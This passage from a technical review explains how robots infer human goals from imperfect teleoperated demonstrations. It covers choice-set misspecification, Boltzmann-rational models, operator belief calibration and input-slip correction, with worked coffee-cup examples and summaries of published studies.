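Letting a partly trained policy do the easy parts also reduces the operator's burden. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, extended the RoboTurk platform so that an operator could watch a policy in a web browser, take over by holding a button on a phone, and release the button to let the policy continue. This addresses covariate shift, because the operator demonstrates how to recover from situations that the policy gets into.

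The recorder labels every step as human or robot. Human steps are usually a minority, so training draws equally from both groups. If a dataset contains 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human ones, each human step gets nine times the weight of a robot step. The robot steps remain in the data to keep the next policy from changing so much that it makes entirely new mistakes.

The researchers tested the method in simulation, starting with 30 full demonstrations and adding three rounds of interventions. For comparison, operators recorded an equal amount of additional human data in the form of full demonstrations. In a threading task with one operator, the policy succeeded in 87.3% of trials with interventions and 76.7% with full demonstrations. In a coffee-machine task with three operators, the average success rates were 87.5% with interventions and 64.9% with full demonstrations. When only the human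 steps were kept, the success rates were 75.3% for threading and 69.6% for the coffee machine, so the benefit depended largely on how the algorithm used the data.

The comparison counted only the steps in which a person controlled the robot. Operators also had to watch the policy and judge when to step in, so the saving in their time is smaller than the saving in data. The method could be hard for newcomers, who would have to take control at the most delicate moments, such as when a coffee pod is about to hit the rim of its holder. The study did not compare operators with different levels of experience.

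### The designer's share of the recording

Guidance and assistance make demonstrations more uniform partly by replacing the demonstrator's choices with the designer's. In Sun and colleagues' training, experts chose the path, the grasp and the speed limit. Their speed bar would have let someone carry hot coffee slowly, but the tube would have turned red if they had detoured around a laptop. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that if the original demonstrator poured breakfast cereal before the milk, the interface will push everyone else to do the same, whatever they prefer.

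Assistance can also hide what the operator did. Suppose the interface blends the operator's command h_t with its own command g_t:

a_t = (1 − α_t) h_t + α_t g_t

If the operator commands a tilt of 10 degrees, the interface commands zero, and α_t is 0.8, the recorded tilt is 2 degrees. An unassisted operator who commanded 2 degrees would produce the same recording. If the recorder also stores α_t and g_t, software can recover the 10 degrees. With a full axis lock, α_t is 1 and the operator's command has no effect on the result, so only a separate record of the raw input can preserve it. A perfectly level cup may then mean that the person wanted it level, or only that they found the lock convenient.

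To keep the person's contribution identifiable, a dataset would need to include:

- the raw device input, the mapping in use, the command after assistance and the robot's actual motion, all with matching timestamps;
- the start, end and settings of each primitive, and whether a person or the policy triggered it;
- a label at every step for who was in control;
- the examples, colors, warnings and written advice that the operator received, with the version of the software that produced them;
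- rejected attempts and the reason for each rejection, since deleting them makes a preference look more common than it was;
- an anonymous identifier for the person, the number of the attempt, and what the person said they were trying to do.

Existing systems record parts of this. Mandlekar and colleagues label who was in control, and Van Haastregt and colleagues store the button presses. Training is harder to account for because its influence remains after the cues are gone, and nothing in later recordings marks it. The best available reference is demonstrations from the same person before training, like those Sun and colleagues collected. Even these mix the person's preferences with their early mistakes, so collectors would also need to ask which changes the person wanted.

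## How a learner mistakes clumsy control for a goal

Reward inference treats each demonstration as the person's choice among the motions the robot could have made. A person new to the interface may have been unable to produce many of those motions, and a learner that doesn't allow for this can mistake poor control for a preference.

### The noisy-choice formula

Researchers commonly describe the person's choice with the noisy-choice formula, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

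P(ξ | r) = exp(βr(ξ)) / Σ exp(βr(ξ′))

- ξ is the demonstration, such as the whole path of an arm carrying a cup.
- r is a candidate reward function, and r(ξ) is the score it gives the demonstration.
- β is how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. At zero they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best one.
- The sum runs over every demonstration ξ′ that the learner thinks the person could have given.

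The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. It multiplies that probability by P(ξ | r) for each demonstration and rescales the results so they add to one.

The numerator depends only on what the person did, but the denominator is a sum over the motions they could have chosen, which the recording doesn't contain. Standard methods assume they could have chosen any motion the robot can make.

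### The spilled cup in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sum matters. A robot carrying a cup of coffee can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it, but a novice with a joystick can manage only 75% or 100%. The learner starts with two candidate rewards that it considers equally likely. "Keep upright" is minus the fraction spilled, and "spill" is plus the fraction spilled. β is 5. The novice wants to keep the cup upright and spills 75%, the least they can manage.

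If the learner assumes that all five outcomes were possible for the novice, the formula gives

P(75% | keep upright) = e^−3.75 / (e^0 + e^−1.25 + e^−2.5 + e^−3.75 + e^−5) ≈ 0.017

P(75% | spill) = e^3.75 / (e^0 + e^1.25 + e^2.5 + e^3.75 + e^5) ≈ 0.205

The probability of "keep upright" is then 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.205), or about 8%. If the learner knows that only 75% and 100% were possible, the two likelihoods become 0.777 and 0.223, and the probability of "keep upright" rises to about 78%. The table adds two other assumptions and shows the results when the novice gives the same demonstration three times.

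| Spills the learner thinks were possible | "Keep upright" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 8% | 0.06% |
| 50, 75, 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75, 100% (correct) | 78% | 98% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

More demonstrations make the mistake in the first row worse. The same limit caused all three spills, but the learner treats each one as a separate choice by the novice not to keep the carry level. Each demonstration favors "spill" by about 12 to 1, and the learner multiplies these odds together.

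Lowering β to allow for more human error doesn't solve the problem either, because it only delays the wrong conclusion. With β at 1, the learner's model allows for much sloppier choices, and "keep upright" is at 38% after one demonstration but falls to 0.7% after ten.

### Assuming too much or too little ability

A robot rarely knows exactly what a person can do, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked which kind of error in its estimate is safer. Their proofs rest on three assumptions: the person always gives the best demonstration they can, the learner's assumed choice set includes that demonstration, and no two demonstrations earn the same score. Under these assumptions, each demonstration either rules out a given reward function or is consistent with it.

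Under these assumptions, a learner that overestimates the person's ability is at least as confident as one with the true choice set, because a longer list of alternatives rules out more reward functions. In the worst case, it becomes certain of the wrong one. A learner that underestimates the person's ability is at most as confident as one with the true set, and it can't rule out the true reward function, because a demonstration that is the best of everything the person can do is also the best of any shorter list that includes it.

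Underestimating may mean the learner learns nothing. If its list contains only the demonstration, every reward function explains the demonstration equally well, so the learner's beliefs don't change. The last row of the table is an example.

The guarantee about the true reward depends on people choosing perfectly. Someone who doesn't care about tilt may happen to carry the cup at a slight angle. If all the alternatives on the learner's list tilt the cup further, the learner will conclude that this person wants it level.

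The learner also can't just wait for the person to reveal their choice set, because people trying to teach a task avoid their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the cup turns over in any of 50 demonstrations.

Their method therefore generates alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, on the principle that a person could probably have done something similar or simpler. It does so in three ways:

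- **Noisy deformations** bend the recorded path slightly, as if the person had made small random slips.
- **Sparse inputs** follow the recorded path as closely as possible with less use of the joystick.
- **Consistent inputs** also follow the path, but with fewer changes from one joystick command to the next.

The sparse version looks for the sequence of inputs U that minimizes

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

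where g(U) is the motion those inputs produce, ‖U‖₁ is the total amount of input, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against similarity. The consistent version replaces the last term with a penalty on changes in input. For a novice carrying coffee, holding the stick still or correcting less often would usually spill more. Next to these alternatives, the actual demonstration looks like an effort to keep the cup upright.

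Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated people in four environments. In one, the person steered around lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the person could change their input only so often, which imitated human reaction time. In the fourth, three cars drove through an obstacle course at once, but the person could steer only one at a time. Across a range of β values, learners were overconfident when they assumed too much ability and cautious when they assumed too little. The new method recovered from the flawed demonstrations what the simulated people wanted.

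The user study with ten students included two tasks besides the coffee carry. In one, the task was to drop trash into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In the other, the task was to stack a marker while the software added random noise to the robot's motion. Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task. The learner started with a list of motion features that might matter and estimated the weight of each.

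The researchers compared three learners. The standard one assumed that participants could have given any demonstration, and it learned to reproduce their flawed behavior. The second considered only noisy deformations. The full method came closer to the true weights than the second did, and it produced nearly ideal motions. Participants who saw the results rated the full method higher than the other two (p < 0.01).

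The study is good evidence that a learner can infer the goal despite a device's limits, but it provides less evidence about operators who are unfamiliar with the device. The researchers built the difficulties into the robot, so a skilled operator would have faced them too. Some of the method's settings, such as λ, may also need tuning for each environment. If λ is too low, the alternatives hardly differ from the demonstration, so the learner gains little.

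### Which errors about ability do the most harm

A person's choice set can be small for reasons other than poor control. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot whose model includes the cheaper pack among the options the shopper considered will infer that they like flashy packaging. An operator whose video feed hides a gap behind an obstacle likewise doesn't consider the better route through it.

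Freedman and colleagues classified errors in the choice set, the learner's list of demonstrations the person could have given, by two properties. The first is whether the list omits real options, includes extra ones, or does both. The second is whether the person could actually have given the best demonstration found on either the learner's list or the true one. They then simulated people crossing four grids that contained lava, with six random pairs of choice sets for each kind of error on each grid.

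The table shows average regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have with the correct choice set. A negative value means the error helped.

| Learner's list | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

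The first three errors did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when the person would give the same demonstration from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. An error about options the person would never have picked is therefore harmless on average. Harm arises when a limit changes what the person demonstrates, as it does for the novice with the cup.

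The last row is the worst because the person's demonstration can then be the worst option the learner considers. In the cup illustration, this would happen if the learner considered 0, 25, 50 and 75% but overlooked 100%. The novice's best effort would look like the largest spill possible, and the probability of "keep upright" would fall to about 2%. In the simulations, some learners inferred that the person wanted to cross as much lava as possible.

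The average regret of 2.059 is a rough figure, however, because the worst of the 24 runs in the last row had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average. The median regret was zero for every kind of error.

Freedman and colleagues suggest making the learner's list of options long, which seems to contradict Jonnavittula and Losey. They suggest this because extra options helped slightly when the person could give the best demonstration, and because a long list is less likely to leave out something the person can do. But newcomers often can't give the best demonstration. In that case, a long list leads to the error in the fourth row of the table, while a short list that includes the newcomer's best effort leads to the error in the first row, where regret was lower (0.04 against 0.228). This difference favors the short list for newcomers, though the results varied enough between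 runs that it could be due to chance.

The two papers also differ on confidence. In the grid simulations, extra options tended to make the learner underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that extra options make it overconfident. Their proof assumes perfect choices, while the simulations assume noisy ones, which can lead to either error. In the cup illustration, adding 50% to the correct list lowers the learner's confidence from 78% to 50%. Adding 0% and 25% as well makes the learner 92% confident in the wrong goal.

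### Why random noise is a poor model of a new interface

The noisy-choice formula allows for mistakes but treats them as independent. Over 25 recordings, random slips of about 10 degrees leave the average tilt of a cup only about 2 degrees off. But if a misunderstanding makes the operator tilt the cup 10 degrees too far left every time, the average is also 10 degrees off.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem using a commuter who can take three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the learner knows that the goal is to get to work quickly, the noisy-choice formula still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each earlier trip as an unrelated accident. If the learner doesn't know the goal, it can explain the four trips only by concluding that the commuter values something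 about route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the formula on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game was known, so they tested only how well each model predicted a player's next action. In all three kitchen layouts, the noisy-choice model did no better than chance.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative to the noisy-choice formula assumes that a person chooses a whole way of behaving, or policy π, with probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Under this model, a player who has gone around an obstacle on the right will probably do so again. The model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes, and it predicted their actions almost as well as a model trained on many other people's games. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisy-choice formula can't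 explain behavior when the goal is known, it can't recover the right goal from behavior. They did not test whether their own model could infer goals.

Errors on an unfamiliar interface are often systematic. Reddy and colleagues trace some of them to wrong beliefs about the controls. A device can also push everyone's recordings in the same direction. For example, people using hand tracking in a study by Vanc and colleagues reported vertical movements they hadn't intended. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices were typically slower, less stable and more error-prone than experts.

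Collecting data from more newcomers doesn't cancel out these errors, because newcomers share many of them. If a hundred beginners each spill 75% of the coffee, a learner with the wrong choice set has what looks like overwhelming evidence that people like to spill it.

The errors also shrink with practice, which neither the noisy-choice formula nor a fixed choice set accounts for. Vanc and colleagues note that when people repeated a demonstration, later attempts were typically more direct and reliable. Suppose the novice with the cup spills 75% at first, but can spill as little as 25% after some practice. If the learner applies the later choice set to the first attempt, it will put "keep upright" at 22% from that attempt alone, when the correct figure is still 78%. A learner that has the order of the attempts could use a different choice set for each.

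### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of a person is perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. For any task with continuous actions, they show how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, but whose demonstrations lead it to infer a badly wrong reward. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset.

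They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ* stands for the true parameters of the reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then under certain conditions

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the person's behavior diverges from the learner's model of it, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood of an action peaks around particular reward parameters. The main condition is that once raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Many kinds of behavior satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that doesn't.

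The bound is reassuring only when D is small, and a novice can make it large. In the cup illustration, a learner whose model includes all five outcomes gives someone who wants the cup upright about a 2% chance of spilling 75% or more. The novice spills that much every time, so D is about 3.8. It would be zero for a model that matched the person exactly.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on human data by having ten people play Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the player was trying to land. Players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes near-perfect piloting could mistake such a crash for an attempt to land closer to the middle.

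The researchers trained one cloned policy on the ten people's combined data and used it as the demonstrator. As they gradually changed the learner's model of the demonstrator from near-perfect piloting to the clone's actual behavior, the error in the inferred landing site fell. In separate simulations, they used partly trained demonstrators to represent people who are still learning. The inferred reward was again more accurate when the demonstrator behaved more like the learner's model.

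These results suggest that even a partial correction for clumsiness is worthwhile. But the improved models were based on the players' own behavior, and a robot has no such data for a new operator. The players also came from the researchers' laboratories, so they may not represent the general public.

### Copying the spill without an opinion about it

Behavioral cloning copies the person's actions without using a choice set or inferring why they acted, so a policy cloned from the novice would spill about 75% of the coffee. A learner that had inferred the "spill" reward would pour out the whole cup, and one with the correct choice set would try to spill nothing. Reward inference can therefore do much better or much worse than the demonstration, while cloning stays close to it.

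A cloned policy reproduces the limits of the interface used to demonstrate the task. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people control an arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. A policy cloned from these demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object because it copied the slow, segmented movement.

The new method took 12 seconds. It learns a score for how close each state is to the end of the task and ignores the actions the person took to get there. The robot then practices by trial and error and can find shortcuts that the joystick didn't allow. In a simple simulated grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, while the robot could also move diagonally. Only the new method found the diagonal route. The comparison methods, including other forms of reward inference, stayed on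 the demonstrated path.

The method of Li, Jain and colleagues assumes that the person reaches the correct final state, but inefficiently. This assumption fits a demonstration slowed by the joystick, but not one in which the person spills a cup, because that demonstration ends in a state they didn't want. The method could also remove slowness that the person intended.

Cloning can be made more forgiving without inferring a reward. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, replace each recorded action a with a set of actions that the person might have meant:

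C(s, a) = {a′ : ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Δ}

Training lets the policy choose any action in this set and favors policies that are confident and act alike in similar states. Suppose newcomers move the gripper by 1.6, 2.1 and 2.3 cm in nearly the same situation. With Δ at 0.4 cm, the policy can choose 2 cm for all three. For actions scaled to a maximum size of one, Sagheb and Losey recommend a Δ of about 0.2 for skilled demonstrators and 0.5 for people who make many mistakes. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes too simple and loses details of the task.

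In a test of the method, 20 people practiced with a joystick for two to five minutes and then used it to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, policies trained with the new method hit the puck more often than those from ordinary cloning or two other methods designed for imperfect data (p < 0.001).

This approach suits random errors better than systematic ones. If every newcomer moves 1.5 cm when they mean to move 2 cm, the recorded actions are already simple and consistent, and nothing in the training corrects the policy toward 2 cm. Sagheb and Losey's simulations did not test this case, because their artificial errors were all random and centered on the correct action. The air hockey players may have made systematic errors, but the experiment didn't separate these from random ones.

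### Few tests with real newcomers

Very few experiments measure how accurately a learner infers goals from real people who are new to an interface. The user study by Jonnavittula and Losey comes closest, but it had only ten participants and used difficulties that practice would not have removed. Hong and colleagues used human data, but replaced the ten players with a single cloned demonstrator. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play a game with assistance, but tested reward inference only in simulation.

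Two other studies measured something similar with different kinds of teaching. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 15 people taught a robot arm by pushing it, five for each of three tasks, and the researchers scored how well the robot's final motion completed the task. Pushing an arm avoids the mapping problems of a joystick, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar controls. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), non-expert users taught a robot individual features of a task, and the researchers compared the resulting reward with a known correct one. The users gave special traces for each feature, which are easier to interpret than an ordinary demonstration of the whole task.

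Researchers need to know the true goal to score an inferred one, so they usually assign it. Participants told to keep a cup level have no preference of their own about spilling. An operator at home might not mind spilling a few drops, and a learner that always attributes spills to poor joystick control would wrongly infer that this person wanted to avoid them.

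## Inferring what the operator meant to do

To tell an operator's clumsy control from a preference, a learner needs evidence of how that operator uses the device, collected separately from the demonstrations it interprets. Researchers have modeled three sources of error this way: wrong beliefs about the controls, slips in operating them, and operator goals missing from the robot's list of possible goals.

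### Fitting the operator's beliefs about the controls

Reddy and colleagues treat an operator's mistakes as choices that would make sense if the controls worked the way the operator believes they do. Their method estimates the operator's internal model of the controls from tasks with known goals, then uses it to interpret the operator's actions in tasks with unknown goals.

Three equations connect belief to action:

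π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is how well the operator expects things to turn out if they take action a in state s.
- R is the reward function.
- T is the internal model, the operator's belief about which state s′ will follow.
- V(s) is the value of being in state s, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

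The first equation makes better actions more likely without making them certain. If twisting a joystick right has a Q of 2 and twisting it left has a Q of 0, the operator twists right 88% of the time. The second is the soft Bellman equation, which requires each Q to follow from the reward and what the operator believes will happen next.

Standard reward inference uses the real behavior of the robot for T and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues first do the reverse:

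1. The operator performs several tasks with assigned goals, so R is known for each.
2. The algorithm gives each task its own Q, because the goals differ, but uses one T for all of them, because the operator has the same beliefs throughout.
3. It adjusts Q and T to make the recorded actions as probable as possible while satisfying the soft Bellman equation.
4. For a new task, it keeps T fixed and searches for R.

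In step 3, the algorithm minimizes

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

where δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation and ρ sets the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, Q could fit the actions perfectly and reveal nothing about T. The algorithm also can't learn T by predicting the recorded motion, because the recording contains where the robot went and not where the operator expected it to go.

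Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user who steered a point with arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user acted as if they controlled velocity and the point had no inertia. The user therefore overshot the target, swung back and forth around it, or left the area. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs from demonstrations of 49 tasks.

The reward inference experiment used a grid of 49 squares and a simulated user who had mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere. Each inferred reward was scored by how much true reward a policy trained on it collected. Standard inference failed to learn the user's goals from these demonstrations. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the estimate of the user's internal model of the controls in place of the real controls. However, the simulated user supplied 1,000 demonstrations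 per training task, far more than a newcomer could be asked to give.

### Why calibration needs known goals

Suppose a joystick is reversed, so that pushing right moves the gripper left, and an operator pushes right. The operator may want the bowl on the right and not know about the reversal, or may know about it and want the bowl on the left. Both explanations predict the same pushes, so further recordings of this task can't separate them.

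This example assumes that the two goals are equally likely, that the operator is equally likely to know or not know about the reversal, and that they push in the direction they consider correct 90% of the time. After any number of pushes to the right, the probability that they want the right-hand bowl is still 50%. If the researcher first asks them to reach for the right-hand bowl and they push right, the probability that they don't know about the reversal rises to 90%. A further push to the right, with the goal unknown, makes the right-hand bowl 82% likely. If there are three such calibration pushes instead of one, the further push makes it about 90% likely, which is the most a single push can do when 10% of pushes go the wrong way.

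This example is easy because it has only two possible beliefs. A more flexible internal model can fit almost anything the operator does on one task, even when the goal is known, because it can represent an operator who expects every action to lead straight to the target. Calibrating on several tasks rules this out, since the operator can't expect the same push to lead to every target. In the grid simulations, the estimated internal model became more accurate as the number of training tasks increased.

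Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model to confusions between available actions. Under this restriction, the operator might press "left" and expect the effect of "down", but wouldn't expect the robot to jump across the room. The restriction helped in some cases when the confusion was the same across the grid. When the confusion varied by location, the internal model was much harder to learn and the restriction had mixed effects.

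They also compared their method with one that estimated the reward and the internal model together, without separate calibration. The joint method did better than chance but much worse than calibrating first. Their own algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but they found that leaving the rewards unknown usually made the correct internal model too difficult to learn.

Even with a perfect internal model, several reward functions can explain the same behavior. Rawat and Rust note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists face the same problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if actions have sufficiently different effects in each, and it presents algorithms for choosing which environments to request demonstrations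 in. For robot teaching, this suggests recording the same person with two interfaces, such as a joystick that tilts the cup as it moves and one that doesn't. The learner would then need to calibrate the person's beliefs about both interfaces.

Operators still have other preferences when they are assigned a goal. Suppose a researcher asks an operator to carry a cup to a table, and the operator moves slowly because they dislike sudden movements. If the calibration accounts only for the goal of reaching the table, the slowness may be mistaken for a misjudgment of the robot's speed. Calibration is therefore safest with tasks that leave little room for personal style, such as touching a marked point as directly as possible.

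### What the Lunar Lander players believed

Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on 12 people, who played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used to study reward inference. The game had nine possible landing sites. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers balanced the order across participants.

The researchers generated 100 random versions of the game's physics and looked for the mixture of them under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, and the best-fitting mixture ran slower than the real game. Players fired their engines as if they underestimated gravity, and often crashed.

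The assistance converted each player's action into one that would have the effect they seemed to expect. If a player's thrust would have slowed the craft gently in the slower game, the software looked for a thrust that would do the same in the real one:

a_t = argmin_a D(T_φ(s′ | s_t, h_t) ‖ T_real(s′ | s_t, a))

Here h_t is the player's input, T_φ is the estimated internal model, T_real is the real physics, and D measures how much their predictions differ. With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both), and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

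Slow reactions could also explain the improvement, which Reddy and colleagues take as a reason for confidence in the estimated beliefs. A player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but reacts slowly would still act as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84, so it may have helped mainly by giving them more time. The estimated model was useful for assistance either way, but the study can't establish that players held those beliefs.

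The researchers built each new participant's assistance from the unassisted rounds of earlier participants, then fitted a model to the new participant's own rounds and checked that it matched. If newcomers to a device share the same misunderstanding, a project could estimate it once and apply it to the next person from their first recording. Game speed is a single number, though, and the internal models in the paper's continuous tasks had at most seven parameters. A robot arm whose response depends on its posture would probably need many more, and people could differ more in what they believe about it.

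People may also plan with a simpler model than the one they know to be true. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes inferring rewards from a demonstrator who plans this way. For example, an operator may know that moving the arm sideways also tilts the cup, but ignore the tilt while concentrating on an obstacle. Telling this operator about the tilt wouldn't help, because they already know.

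### Separating a slip from a decision

An operator with correct beliefs can still produce the wrong input. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish between what the person wants the robot to do, the input they mean to give and the input the device measures. They apply this distinction to a sip-and-puff device, a straw through which people with severe motor impairments control a wheelchair or robot with their breath. Soft and hard breaths are different commands, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can easily turn one into the other.

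If a is the intended action, i the intended input and m the measured input, then

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) Σ_i P(m | i) P(i | a)

P(a) is how likely action a is given the task, before the measurement is taken into account. P(i | a) is how likely the person is to choose input i for that action, which captures confusion about the controls. P(m | i) is how likely the device is to measure m when the person means i, which captures slips. The sum covers every input the person might have meant.

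Suppose that a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff switches its control mode. The robot is halfway along a straight path, so "move" has a prior probability of 0.9 and "switch" has 0.1. The person knows the controls, but each kind of puff comes out as the other 20% of the time. The device measures a hard puff:

- Move: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Switch: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The probability that the person meant to move is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, even though a hard puff is the command to switch. If the person also picks the wrong kind of puff 10% of the time, this probability rises to 76%, because the measured puff is less informative and so the prior counts for more.

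The prior therefore decides the result, and it can be wrong. If the two actions had been equally likely beforehand, the probability that the hard puff meant "move" would have been only 20%. With a prior of 0.9, software that always chose the most probable action would replace every hard puff with a movement, even when the person wanted to switch. Gopinath and colleagues reduce this risk by intervening only when the uncertainty is below a threshold. At 69% the uncertainty is 0.89 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for two options, so software with a strict threshold would not replace the hard puff.

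The researchers calibrated the model separately for each of ten participants, using two tests that don't require the software to guess what the person wants. In one test, participants saw an action, such as a mode switch, and had five seconds to choose the matching input, which measured confusion about the controls. In the other, they saw the name of an input, such as "Soft Puff", and tried to produce it, which measured slips.

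Participants then used the device to steer a simulated robot along set paths, moving it along one of two axes or rotating it, one motion at a time. Each person completed 36 trials of up to 50 seconds, divided equally among no assistance, filtering and correction. Filtering blocked inputs that the software classified as unintended, while correction replaced them with its estimate of the intended input.

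Participants finished fastest, succeeded most often and reported the lowest workload with correction. They took longer with filtering than with no assistance. Filtering kept blocking a person's wrong command until they worked out the right one, whereas without assistance they could sometimes reach the same mode by a longer route. Both kinds of assistance kept mode switches in successful trials at the minimum of five, compared with up to 15 without assistance.

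The set paths determined the best action at every point, which gave the software an unusually good prior. The study is therefore good evidence that a personal model of slips can help when the task is known, but it did not test goal inference. In a demonstration with an unknown goal, software using a prior based on the shortest path would classify a deliberate detour as a series of slips.

In the researchers' simulations, the advantage of correction over filtering and no assistance shrank as confusion about the controls increased, so the method is least effective for complete beginners. Its two calibration tests could still help with a joystick or SpaceMouse by showing whether a newcomer needs an explanation of the mapping or a device that is easier to handle.

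### Inputs that fit none of the robot's hypotheses

Modeling beliefs and slips helps only if the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one. For example, a person might push a robot's arm away from their body when the robot can represent distance from the table but not from people. Standard methods will then find some change in height and treat it as the purpose of the push.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, have the robot learn less from a push when it is an inefficient way to produce the change the robot detected. Someone who wants the arm lower should push down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, they probably wanted something else.

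The robot calculates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and k is the number of components in a push. Suppose only downward force affects the known feature. A push of 5 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 26, compared with 25 for the most efficient push, so with k = 2, β̂ is 1. With 10 units sideways, the squared size is 125 and β̂ falls to 0.01.

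From earlier pushes with known purposes, the researchers learned which values of β̂ to expect when a push is relevant to the robot's features and when it isn't. The robot converts β̂ into a weight w between 0 and 1 and updates its estimate of the person's goal by

θ′ = θ − αw(Φ_H − Φ_R)

where θ contains the costs of the features, Φ_R and Φ_H are the feature totals for the robot's path before and after the push, and α sets the learning speed. Standard methods always use w = 1. When w is close to zero, the robot yields to the push but hardly changes its idea of the goal.

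Twelve people who had never used the robot tested the method by correcting how it carried a cup. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot could represent the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. When it couldn't, its final behavior was closer to the desired path with the new method than with the standard method (p = 0.001). When it could, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That fits the method's purpose, since it keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

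*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot estimates the goal together with β, the reliability term in the noisy-choice formula. If every goal on its list fits the demonstration only when β is very low, the list probably lacks the right one, and the robot can ask for clarification.

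Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand to bring a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their body, a feature the robot could not represent, its confidence was low for every goal.

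Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal from those paths. In the second, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path dropped to the table immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. A single gradual demonstration was ambiguous, but the robot inferred the correct goal from all 12 demonstrations together.

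The method's most important limit for newcomers is that it can't tell whether the robot is missing the person's goal or has a wrong model of the person. A newcomer who wants the arm lower but pushes it awkwardly gets the same low β̂ as someone who wants something the robot can't represent. Ignoring an awkward push is safer than learning the wrong thing from it, but the person may have to repeat the push many times.

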